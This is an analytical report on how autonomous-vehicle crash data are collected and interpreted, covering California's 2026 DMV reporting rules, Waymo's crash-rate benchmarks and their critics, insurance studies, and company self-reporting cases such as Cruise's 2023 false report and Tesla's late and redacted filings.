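California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the change as an expansion of collision reporting. The change does expand reporting for deployed vehicles, whose companies now have a clear duty to report, but it reduces reporting of minor crashes because California has adopted the federal thresholds along with the federal form.

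If a van backed into a test car in California in March 2026 and did $400 of damage, the company had to file a collision report (form OL 316). By May, it no longer had to report such a crash if nobody was hurt and the test car had not struck the van. Companies also no longer have to report a crash under manual control if the automation was off for the last 30 seconds before it. A fall in California's collision reports after April 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of safer driving, as with the federal reports after June 2025.

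If NHTSA rescinds its order, companies must still report collisions to the California DMV on the June 2025 terms. If NHTSA only revises the order, test vehicles and deployed vehicles could end up with different reporting thresholds, because the deployment rule allows for an "equivalent" revised requirement and the testing rule has no such wording.

The DMV should also receive more than the public sees in the federal data. Companies must submit the "full content" of each federal report, apparently including any narrative they have asked NHTSA to withhold. The DMV can demand camera footage and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, which companies must keep for three years. In a separate inquiry, it can ask for the software version, which researchers looking for a shared fault would want.

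### Failures without a crash

System failures are the closest replacement for disengagements. A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving. The company must report each one that leads a test driver, or the person in the driver's seat of a deployed Level 3 car, to take over. During testing, the company must report the failure even if a simulation predicts that no crash would have followed.

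This is a narrower measure than disengagements, but it still depends on the company's judgment. If the automation misjudges a cyclist's path and the test driver steps in, most people would call that a safety problem, but the company might reasonably conclude that nothing malfunctioned because every component worked as designed. The DMV's definition includes "degraded" performance, which may or may not cover this case.

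Reports of immobilizations should be more objective. The company must report how the car was moved and how many minutes passed before someone drove it away. It must also report whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or fire station, stopped on rail tracks, or was among several of the company's cars blocking a lane within 50 meters of each other. But a stop counts only if a person has to retrieve or drive the car. According to the Assembly, Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, so many of the 1,593 long stops that night might not have counted as immobilizations.

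Hard-braking reports could help explain why other drivers so often run into autonomous vehicles from behind. A company must report when the automation brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and slows the vehicle by at least 3 meters per second (7 mph). The report includes what the system identified as the reason for braking, and one option is "no recognized object." A cluster of those reports would be an early sign that a fleet was braking for things that weren't there.

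The duty to report braking data applies only to test vehicles, and only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A commercial robotaxi that brakes for no reason on a 25 mph city street is exempt on both counts. A company must submit a year of braking data when it first applies for a deployment permit, but it has no routine duty to keep reporting once its cars are in service. The reports therefore leave out commercial fleets, which do most of the driving.

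The rules are also less strict for privately owned cars, whose makers must count immobilizations and system failures but can omit the date, time, location and vehicle number. Researchers could tell whether such failures were increasing, but not whether they happened at the same junction or on the same evening.

### Police notices

A California police officer who issues one of the new "notices of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" records the alleged violation, the time and place, the license plate and confirmation that the automation was engaged. The company normally has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent because the driving looked dangerous.

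These notices are valuable because the first account comes from outside the company and no crash has to occur. They will cover only a small share of violations, since an officer must witness each one. A notice is also only an allegation, and the rules attach no specific penalty to it.

The Assembly warns that the police have no duty to send the DMV a copy of a notice, so the department might not know if a company failed to forward one. Under the regulations, this problem is limited to traffic stops, where the officer leaves the notice in the car or hands it to a company representative. An officer who issues a notice without stopping the car must send copies to both the company and the DMV.

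### What the public will see

The new reporting rules require companies to send files to the DMV but do not require the DMV to publish them. The department posted OL 316 forms and disengagement data for years, and the new reports arrive as spreadsheets, which are easier to publish and analyze than scanned forms. It is less clear whether the department will publish the narratives, because companies had persuaded NHTSA to keep that text confidential and would probably object.

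The law firm Covington reports that the California Teamsters union vowed to sue over the rules and that leading state and federal policymakers promised to overturn them or cancel their effect. If any of these opponents succeed, collection of the new mileage and failure data could end before the data cover enough driving to be useful.

### Passenger-service data

In California, the DMV decides whether robotaxis may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission regulates their passenger service. Companies file regular reports on that service with the Commission, which publishes data from them. Covington notes that the DMV's new rules do not change the Commission's requirements.

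Passenger data are useful mainly for measuring exposure. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, of which the Assembly counts 32.3 million with passengers aboard. The cars carried no passengers for the other 47%, for example on the way to a pickup. By September 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in the state.

Which miles to count depends on the rate being calculated. A rate for harm to pedestrians should include all 61.5 million miles, because a robotaxi can hit a pedestrian even when it is empty. A rate for passenger injuries should use only the 32.3 million miles driven with passengers, because using the larger figure would make the risk to passengers look about half as high as it was. Neither figure shows what caused a crash or how difficult the streets were.

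### Texas, Arizona, Nevada, Florida and Georgia

By the Assembly's count of federal reports, Arizona had 435 crashes between 2021 and mid-2026 and Texas had 237. Every other state except California had fewer than 100, so Nevada, Florida and Georgia have few crashes to study, whatever their own reporting rules.

Nevada's approach most resembles California's. A 2017 law requires companies to report autonomous-vehicle crashes to the state's DMV if someone is injured or the damage exceeds $750. That threshold is lower than the federal one, but requiring companies to report crashes to an agency does not by itself give researchers a public archive like California's.

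Texas, Arizona, Florida and Georgia relied on their ordinary crash laws when they opened their roads to driverless vehicles. After a serious enough crash, someone acting for the vehicle contacts the police, and an officer writes the report. Those laws did not require companies to file their own crash reports on a form like OL 316 or to report mileage regularly. Texas later required companies to get state authorization for commercial driverless service, but an authorization system only records which companies may operate and does not track how often their vehicles crash.

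Police reports are a poor way to find every autonomous-vehicle crash because officers do not attend many minor collisions and may not record that a vehicle was automated. The federal file is therefore the practical starting point for most researchers studying these four states.

Comparing one state's registry with another's police reports would produce false differences. If a van scraped a Waymo test car in San Francisco in 2024 and caused $300 of damage, the company had to file an OL 316. The same scrape in Phoenix might have left no state record. A count based on state sources would make San Francisco look more dangerous even if the cars crashed equally often in both cities.

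## How do companies produce their own safety summaries?

Nobody can calculate crash rates for California's deployed fleets until the state has several quarters of mileage reports. Waymo has published its own crash rates since September 2024 on a web page called the Safety Impact Data Hub. The first release covered about 22 million driverless miles and, according to The Verge, gave previously unreported mileage for each city. The Verge described the hub as an attempt to win back a public that was turning against autonomous vehicles.

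The comparison requires crash counts and miles driven for both Waymo and human drivers. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* points out that Waymo knows its own crashes exactly, but the human baseline is harder to establish. Most of the work behind the hub, and most of the room for argument, concerns that baseline.

### Which Waymo crashes count

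Waymo starts with the crash reports it files under the federal order and keeps those in which the car had no human driver. It then drops crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was sitting in a legal parking space. Police databases don't count such vehicles as part of a crash, so including them would make Waymo look worse than a human driver with the same record. The comparison therefore leaves out crashes that a robotaxi or a human driver causes without touching anything, and can't show which of them causes more.

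The main page covers four outcomes, regardless of fault: any injury, a serious injury or death, an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and an airbag deployment in the Waymo car. For injuries, Waymo uses the worst one suffered by anyone in the crash, whether a passenger, a pedestrian or someone in another car.

To count serious-injury crashes, Waymo starts with the severity it entered in its own federal report. If that was "serious" or "fatality", Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash only if the officer recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. Human crashes in the benchmark only have to meet the police-report condition. If Waymo enters "moderate" and the officer writes "incapacitating", the crash is missing from Waymo's total. Waymo also marks a crash "unknown" and leaves it out of the count until the police report arrives. Both omissions make Waymo's record look better,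 though probably not by much.

### Building the human benchmark

The benchmark comes from state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo restricts both to passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways. It says its own freeway mileage is still limited. As that mileage grows, the company will need to keep it separate, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets and including it would lower the fleet's crash rate but not the benchmark's.

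Waymo's crash rate counts each Waymo vehicle that crashes, so it should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles among human drivers, not the rate of crashes. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, across 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the more familiar figure of 1.9 understates the human rate by over 40%. The hub uses crashed vehicles for both Waymo and human drivers.

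Waymo also adjusts for where in a city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does three-fifths of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4.4, the rate at which human drivers would crash if they drove in the same places. Waymo makes this calculation with map cells of about half a square mile.

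The adjustment, which Waymo introduced in October 2024, raised the benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes, according to the company's release notes (Waymo, 2025). The adjustment makes sense because passengers mostly want rides in dense areas, where crashes are more common. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for that because the official mileage estimates are annual averages.

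### Crashes that humans do not report

A robotaxi's sensors register minor crashes that two human drivers might settle between themselves without calling the police. If Waymo compared its nearly complete crash record with police data alone, the comparison would leave out some of the human drivers' crashes.

Waymo corrects its injury-crash benchmark for underreporting, using NHTSA's national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. This means multiplying the police count by 100/68, or about 1.47. In the latest release, the corrected benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which implies about 2.57 in the police data. Waymo's rate is 0.67, which is 82% below the corrected benchmark and 74% below the uncorrected one. Removing the location adjustment as well, at its 2024 size, would lower the reduction to about 66%. The exact figure therefore depends on Waymo's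 modeling, but the gap is large even without these two adjustments.

The correction for underreporting is less certain than its two digits suggest. NHTSA's researchers estimated it from police, insurance and telephone-survey data, and Waymo concedes that underreporting may vary between cities and that it has no simple way to calculate the estimate's margin of error. The confidence intervals on the hub cover only chance variation in the number of crashes, so they understate the uncertainty for injury crashes.

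Severe crashes need the correction for underreporting least, because someone calls an ambulance or a tow truck and the police usually come too. Waymo doesn't correct its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, and no estimate of underreporting exists for airbag crashes. If police do miss some of these crashes, the benchmark is too low and makes human drivers look safer than they are. The uncorrected airbag comparison shows the same 82% reduction as the injury comparison, which is reassuring.

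Waymo's page gives two estimates of the share of damage-only crashes that go unreported, 60% and 69.7%. Adjusting for the first would multiply the police count by 2.5 and for the second by 3.3, a difference large enough to change the result of a close comparison. Many of these crashes are also trivial. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo stopped publishing a damage-only comparison after September 2025 because the new federal thresholds left out some minor crashes but kept others, and no data on human drivers follow the same rule.

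### From a rate to a percentage

The latest release covers driving through June 2026, and Waymo announced it on September 24. It gives these rates for all five metropolitan areas together:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
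| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Readers can check Waymo's injury result with simple arithmetic. Its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 3.10 lower than the benchmark rate of 3.77, and 3.10 ÷ 3.77 = 0.82, the published 82% reduction. Multiplying 3.10 by the 271.3 million miles driven gives 841, the number of injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided. The cars had about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected at the benchmark rate.

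By the same arithmetic, the most striking claim, a 95% reduction with 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, rests on about 3 crashes against an expected 58. The previous release, through March 2026, reported a 94% reduction with 47 fewer crashes, or about 3 against 50. The improvement therefore came from another 50 million miles with no serious crash added to the count, at least among those for which Waymo had the police report. Three is a small number, but one or two misclassified cases would not overturn the result. At 95% confidence, a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of up to about 9, which would still be some 85% below the benchmark.

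Subtracting one data release from the next also gives a rough injury rate for the newest driving. Between March and June, the injury count rose by about 27 over 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million, compared with 0.71 up to March. Chance could easily explain the drop, and people may still report injuries from recent crashes. The calculation is still worth repeating because the hub pools every software version since the service began. If a new version made the cars less safe, the change would be hard to see in the pooled rate for a while.

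Comparing releases requires care because the benchmark also changes, which the percentages alone don't show. For injury crashes, it fell from 3.91 in the March release to 3.77 in the June release, and in San Francisco it fell from 7.25 to 6.71. Waymo recalculates the benchmark according to where its cars drive, so expansion into quieter areas may explain the change.

The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and this gap accounts for nearly half of the total difference. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 88 and 169, a reduction of 48%. Injury crashes were below the benchmark by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

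Waymo turned the total into a claim that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, assuming that each avoided crash would have hurt at least one person. That assumption is reasonable, but 841 is an estimate that could be too high, so "at least" is unjustified. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the estimate would be about 515.

### What outsiders can check

Waymo publishes the mileage for each area. A second file lists every crash with its federal report number and the outcomes Waymo assigned to it, so a researcher can check those outcomes against the original report. This file also gives the date and place of each crash, which NHTSA removes from the federal file. Two more files contain the finished comparisons and the miles and human crashes in each map cell. The comparisons include versions without the correction or the location adjustment.

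The release notes record mistakes as well as changes of method. In January 2025, Waymo disclosed that an earlier download had wrongly marked eight injury crashes as having no injury, although the published rates had counted them correctly. Waymo also revised the hub in October 2024 after hearing from the journalist Tim Lee and another reader, Edouard Hesse. Among other changes, it began to count injuries of unknown severity, which added four earlier crashes to the total. It also decided to count a crash in which a minibike rider fell off and the empty minibike slid into a Waymo car, because databases of crashes involving human drivers would have counted it.

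Waymo's researchers have put the methods through peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmarks and 96% fewer at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The hub's results are similar at nearly five times the mileage. Reviewers can judge whether a method is sensible and whether the conclusions follow, but they don't normally audit a company's logs.

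Nobody outside Waymo can confirm the mileage from the published files. This is a weakness, but the true mileage would have to be less than a fifth of the published figure to eliminate an 82% reduction. An error of 5% or 10% would hardly affect the comparison with human drivers, though it could matter when comparing two robotaxi fleets with similar rates. The mileage that California now collects from deployed fleets should allow a partial check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) independently supports the general result. It estimates that Waymo's cars have 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers.

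### What Waymo decides

Waymo publishes its hub voluntarily and has mostly had good reasons for its choices so far. In June 2025 it removed the comparison of police-reported crashes from the main page, explaining that California police records leave out many damage-only crashes, though it kept the results in the downloads. But a company can have a good reason for every change and still show its best measures most prominently, and readers can't tell how Waymo would have acted if its serious-injury figures had been bad.

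Waymo's summary also leaves out some of the cities where it operates. By July 2026 the company was offering public rides in over ten cities, but the June release covers five metropolitan areas and excludes Houston and Dallas, where service began in February. Waymo says it compares only places with enough miles, which is statistically sensible. But this delays the summary's coverage of a fleet's first months in a new city, when unfamiliar roads might cause the most trouble.

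Waymo also uses the results politically. In February 2026 its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told the Senate Commerce Committee in written testimony that the cars had "10 times fewer" serious crashes than human drivers. Shepardson reported for Reuters that federal agencies had just opened investigations into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school and into others that drove past stopped school buses. The statistic was relevant to the hearing, but it doesn't show whether the cars stop for school buses, since illegally passing one usually causes no crash.

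### Objections from safety advocates

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, wrote to the same committee in early 2026 to question Waymo's figures. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports the group's objections and Waymo's replies.

The group found that 45% of the crashes Waymo reports involved a car with no passengers. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so it will have fewer injury crashes even if it drives no better. Waymo admits that this explains part of the benefit, but replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The reply is persuasive on the main point, because crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as crashes with injuries. Empty cars probably still account for some of the 82% reduction in injury crashes, and Waymo's hub doesn't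 show how much.

The group's president, Cathy Chase, added that it makes little sense to claim a safety benefit from trips that carry no one. Her objection has some merit because a robotaxi drives extra miles to reach its passengers. But with an injury-crash rate 82% lower than that of human drivers, it would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before the number of those crashes increased.

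Advocates also calculated that about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers nationally. A fleet that nearly eliminates intersection crashes will have a higher share of rear-end crashes even if its cars are hit from behind no more often than human-driven ones. The hub's figures fit this explanation for injury crashes, because rear-end crashes are also below the benchmark, though by much less than other types. For minor bumps, there is no reliable human rate to compare, so it is unclear whether Waymo cars are hit from behind more often.

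Shaun Kildare, the group's research director, called Waymo's mileage "a drop in the bucket", at about 0.004% of what Americans drive in a year. This is mistaken as a statistical objection. Once the human data cover hundreds of millions of miles, adding more barely reduces the uncertainty, which comes from the number of crashes in the smaller fleet. Waymo gives an example from an earlier release, in which its cars had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below the benchmark. That difference would be statistically significant even if the human data covered only 10 million miles. Kildare's objection does hold for deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough to show a difference in fatal crashes, and it publishes no separate comparison for them.

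Another dispute is about which human drivers to use for comparison. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, and old cars without automatic braking. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and the average driver is the right comparison for that purpose, but not for a sober person with a new car deciding whether to take a robotaxi instead. Waymo says a benchmark for unimpaired drivers is hard to build because official statistics don't record how many miles people drive sober.

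The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, goes much further in its 2026 podcast episode *Waymo is 5.5 times worse than a human driver*, claiming that Waymo's cars are far more dangerous than comparable human-driven ones. That claim and the hub's figures could both be right only if comparable drivers differed enormously from average ones, or if the two sources measured very different outcomes. Insurance data offer one way to test the part of the objection about newer cars.

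### The Swiss Re insurance studies

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims. A claim is made only when someone seeks compensation from the driver's side, so claims come closer than crash reports to measuring crashes for which the driver was responsible. They also don't depend on whether the police came.

The first study, published in 2024, covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims, though few would have been expected at that mileage. The second study covered 25 million miles. Its human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and over 200 billion miles, according to NetChoice, a technology trade association. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Compared with only human-driven cars from model years 2018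 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explained little of the gap.

NetChoice argues that reinsurers have no ideological stake and lose money if they misprice risk. That's a fair reason to trust the human baseline, but a weaker reason to treat the studies as independent, because Waymo collaborated on them and three of the first study's six authors also wrote Waymo's own crash papers. The second study also covers less than a tenth of the miles the fleet has now driven. Both studies are best read as early evidence for a similar conclusion, obtained by a different method.

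### Tesla's reports on supervised driving

Tesla began publishing safety figures in 2018, six years before Waymo launched its hub, but Tesla's figures covered a Level 2 system, which a human supervises. Tesla originally reported the miles driven per crash with Autopilot engaged, alongside an average for all US vehicles. It counted a crash if an airbag or another active restraint deployed, and included crashes in which Autopilot had switched off within the five seconds before impact.

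The national average, by contrast, came from police-reported crashes, many of which set off no airbag. In the 2024 release of Waymo's benchmarks, before the location adjustment, human drivers in its cities had 4.72 police-reported crashes per million miles but only 1.45 airbag crashes. At those rates, a company that compared its own airbag crashes with everyone else's police-reported crashes would appear 69% safer even if its cars drove identically. One mismatch worked against Tesla, because the national average counted crashes instead of crashed vehicles, which makes human drivers look safer.

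The mix of roads was a bigger problem, because drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile, while the national average included city streets. Teslas were also newer than the average car. The figures measured the software together with a supervising driver, so they can't be used to estimate how safe Tesla's robotaxis are without anyone at the wheel.

### Mileage from other operators

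The hub quotes David Zuby, the insurance institute's chief research officer, who hopes that other companies will follow Waymo's example. In August 2026, the Center for Auto Safety complained that Zoox's safety claims lack numbers. It counted 123 collisions in autonomous mode, though that count alone doesn't give a crash rate.

To calculate a useful crash rate for Zoox, Avride, Aurora or Tesla's robotaxi service, an outsider needs the miles driven in each place and period, with driverless miles counted separately. The cumulative totals that companies announce at milestones aren't enough, because they may combine miles driven with and without a safety driver, or cover a different period from the crash reports. California's new quarterly reports should supply some of this data, but they don't cover Texas, where Aurora, Avride and Tesla all operate. Aurora's trucks would also need their own benchmark,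 because Waymo's covers passenger vehicles on surface streets and long-distance trucks spend most of their time on freeways.

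## How do self-reporting incentives shape the record?

The federal crash file, Waymo's hub and California's registry all depend on companies' accounts of their own crashes. Even an honest company has reasons to describe a crash favorably, report it late, or keep the description private.

A flawed report can result from deliberate concealment, honest error or self-serving wording. In deliberate concealment, the company knows an important fact and leaves it out to mislead. In an honest error, the company doesn't know the fact, or its systems lose it. With self-serving wording, every sentence may be true, but the company dwells on what the other driver did and says little or nothing about what its own car did. Outsiders reading the published report often can't tell which of these happened, because that depends on what the company knew and intended, and the evidence is in its own logs, messages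 and video.

### The pressures on each side

Companies have strong legal reasons to report fully. A missing or untruthful federal report can bring daily fines, falsifying one to influence an investigation is a crime, and a company that loses its California permit can no longer do business there. Serious crashes also leave evidence the company doesn't control, such as police reports, hospital records and bystanders' phone videos. If that evidence reveals something the company left out, the company has to answer for the omission as well as the crash.

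Companies have ordinary reasons to withhold or delay information about a crash. An injured person's lawyer can use a frank account in court, reporters can publicize it, and competitors can use it to find weaknesses in the car's software. A late report may attract less attention than a prompt one, and a redacted report gives readers little information.

A company benefits from leaving details out of a crash report unless someone looks closely, in which case the omissions hurt it. Reports should therefore be most candid after serious crashes, which police and journalists look into, and least candid after minor ones, when the only outside witness may be another driver.

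### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The best-documented omission involves Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, signed in September 2024, sets out the facts. So does *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, in which the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a criminal settlement that November.

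On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran her over and stopped with her underneath it. Its detection system didn't register her there, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise communicated with NHTSA five times over the next month:

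| Date | What Cruise provided | Was the dragging disclosed? |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, morning | A video call, with a spoken summary and a video | No; that part of the video failed to play |
| October 3 | A copy of the video | Yes |
| October 3, afternoon | The one-day report | No |
| October 11 | The ten-day report | No |
| November 3 | An updated report | Yes |

The reporting form required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", so Cruise had to include the dragging. NHTSA said it discovered the omission after viewing video it had requested from the company, according to SFist (2024). Cruise had sent the footage before it filed the first written report, but it did not correct the written record for a month.

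California regulators may have seen even less at first. CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* reports that the video Cruise originally showed them ended when the car first stopped, just before the dragging.

The state imposed the heaviest consequences. The California DMV withdrew Cruise's license, and the company suspended driverless service nationwide, according to Fortune (2024). A month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. By January 2024, the Justice Department was also investigating, according to Liedtke (2024).

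The fines were small by comparison. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept at least two years of closer supervision. It also admitted to the criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise cooperate, set up a compliance program and report on it annually.

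Under the supervision terms, Cruise had to report every 90 days on its software updates, its cars' known traffic violations, and its vehicles and mileage in each zip code. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage under the general order, but the settlement let it get the figures from one company. The data had little time to become useful, because Cruise soon went out of business. NHTSA cited the closure, along with the recall, when it ended its separate defect investigation.

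Cruise's admission makes this a case of deliberate concealment, but an odd one, because a company determined to hide the dragging would hardly have given NHTSA the whole video on the first day. The charge covers intent to "influence" an investigation as well as to obstruct it, so Cruise could be guilty without expecting to keep the dragging secret forever. It may have only wanted the crash to look better in the written account, which more people would read.

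The consent order also covers four other reports, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries. After reviewing its past filings, Cruise added "necessary details" about what the automation had done. These reports are harder to classify, because the details could have been missing through carelessness or because someone preferred to focus on the other party. NHTSA required Cruise to submit a plan that promoted "objective reporting", with the facts presented so that the automation's role was clear. The agency evidently thought that wording and emphasis needed attention as well as factual accuracy.

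### What it takes to find an omission

The crash was serious enough that NHTSA asked for video, which showed the dragging that the report had left out. NHTSA doesn't do this for most crashes. The federal order doesn't require companies to submit footage with their reports, and the agency reviews most reports only briefly. An investigator who has only the narrative can notice that it is vague or inconsistent, but can't tell that it leaves out a later event.

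Video can omit important evidence if the company decides where the clip ends. Footage of only the approach and the first impact would have made Cruise's car look like an unlucky second party to someone else's crash, because the part that revealed a software fault came after the car had stopped.

Cruise itself found the four other incomplete reports, and NHTSA accepted its assurance that the search had been reasonable and in good faith. The defect investigation also drew on Cruise's own searches, which identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five were collisions and three caused injuries. Those figures may well be right, but investigators depend on companies to search their own records properly, so the number of omissions that regulators have exposed is a poor guide to how many exist.

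Former employees can provide another check. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA about former Tesla workers who had labeled video from customers' cars. The workers described seeing Teslas hit a concrete wall, fail to avoid a construction zone and nearly strike children. Such accounts can prompt an investigation, but without dates and places they are hard to match to particular crash reports.

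### Tesla's late reports

The dispute over Tesla's federal crash reports began with their timing. On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query into Tesla, an investigation of whether a company is meeting its legal duties. According to the opening summary of *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (NHTSA, 2025), Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, though most were due within one or five days of the company receiving notice. Tesla had submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

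NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla on September 25, lists 123 of these reports. NHTSA asked when Tesla first received notice of each crash, which matters because the deadline runs from notice. If a fault kept a car's crash data from reaching Tesla, and nobody else told the company about the crash, its report may not have been late. If the data had been in Tesla's systems all along, the company would find it harder to argue that the report was on time.

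Preliminary information suggested that faulty communication modules in some cars had played a part, which would fit an honest error. But NHTSA had also received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes with its driver assistance engaged and that Tesla had not reported them. Faulty modules wouldn't explain those cases, and in September the agency demanded a list of every such crash.

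On October 10, NHTSA replaced that letter with a revised *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which dropped the request for the list. NHTSA instead asked how Tesla handled complaints and lawsuits that its own data didn't corroborate. The agency also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which NHTSA knew about from a newspaper article, and asked Tesla to confirm that it had finished searching its "older data" for other reportable crashes. Tesla's answers were due on November 21, 2025. No outcome was public by early December 2026, so there is no official finding that Tesla broke the order, deliberately or not.

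Tesla's late batch of reports can mislead researchers even if the cause of the delay was innocent. Copies of the federal file downloaded before the batch arrived contain too few Tesla crashes, and only a later download corrects the count. Sorting the reports by filing date shows a surge that never happened on the road, which disappears when they are sorted by the month of the crash.

### Tesla's withheld narratives

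Tesla withheld the narratives of its robotaxi crashes on the stated grounds that they were confidential business information. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (February 2026) described Tesla as the only autonomous-vehicle operator to redact its crash narratives completely, while Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro published detailed accounts.

The risk of helping rivals is hard to accept as a reason for Tesla to withhold whole narratives when four competitors publish theirs. Tesla could have withheld only the details that might help a rival, such as how the software classified an object, and published the rest, such as the fact that a car backed into a post.

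Tesla changed its practice in May 2026 and released all 17 of its robotaxi narratives, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Electrek concluded that the automation was not at fault in most of the crashes, but found some of the others concerning. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator was driving the car in at least two crashes. Those two are poor evidence of how Tesla's software drives, though they raise questions about its remote driving.

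Secrecy may have hurt Tesla, because a company that redacts its crash narratives can't use them to defend itself. While the narratives were hidden, EVXL could use Tesla's own benchmark to calculate that the robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers, but readers couldn't see how many of those crashes other people had caused.

Tesla's robotaxi narratives seem to have stayed public. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026. But Tesla still withholds information about crashes involving its Level 2 systems. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged when the fatal crashes occurred, and that Tesla redacted the reasons. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in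 three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes and again raised the problem of redacted federal records.

A safety researcher would want to know why a car stopped in a live lane. The public fields show that someone died and that the system was engaged, but not whether the driver or the software stopped the car. NHTSA receives the full report, so these redactions are not concealment in the sense of the Cruise case, but they do prevent anyone else from checking whether the agency is responding properly.

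Tesla also claims confidentiality for material it gives investigators. In March 2026, it asked NHTSA to protect marked information about eight reported incidents, citing the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). Detailed vehicle data may deserve that protection more than a short crash description does.

### Why companies guard crash data

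Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, asked people in the industry why companies share so little data. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people from twelve organizations, recruited through the researchers' own professional networks, for 50 to 90 minutes each. Half worked in the traditional car industry and half in specialized autonomous driving, including one university professor.

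The interviewees worried more about what rivals could learn from shared data than about privacy or technical difficulty. Most already blurred faces in their footage, and their companies had ways to handle huge files. But from a collection of crashes and near-crashes, a rival can learn which situations a company considers dangerous, how it builds its machine-learning systems and where those systems fail. One interviewee said the data could even expose prototypes the company had never released. Interviewees also worried about liability, since the recordings often show human drivers breaking the law.

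Companies spend heavily to find and label the few important seconds in an enormous amount of driving data. One interviewee described an in-house labeling team of 600 to 700 people. Another called data "the new gold" because the first company to solve a problem with it is the first to reach the market. But the interviewees also saw waste, with test cars from many companies driving the same Bay Area streets to collect much the same data.

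Twelve interviews can show what kinds of reasons exist, but not how common they are. Most of the interviewees were engineers and researchers, who don't usually decide what goes into a federal crash report. They were mainly concerned about sensor recordings and labeled datasets, so the study offers only limited support for wholesale redaction of narratives.

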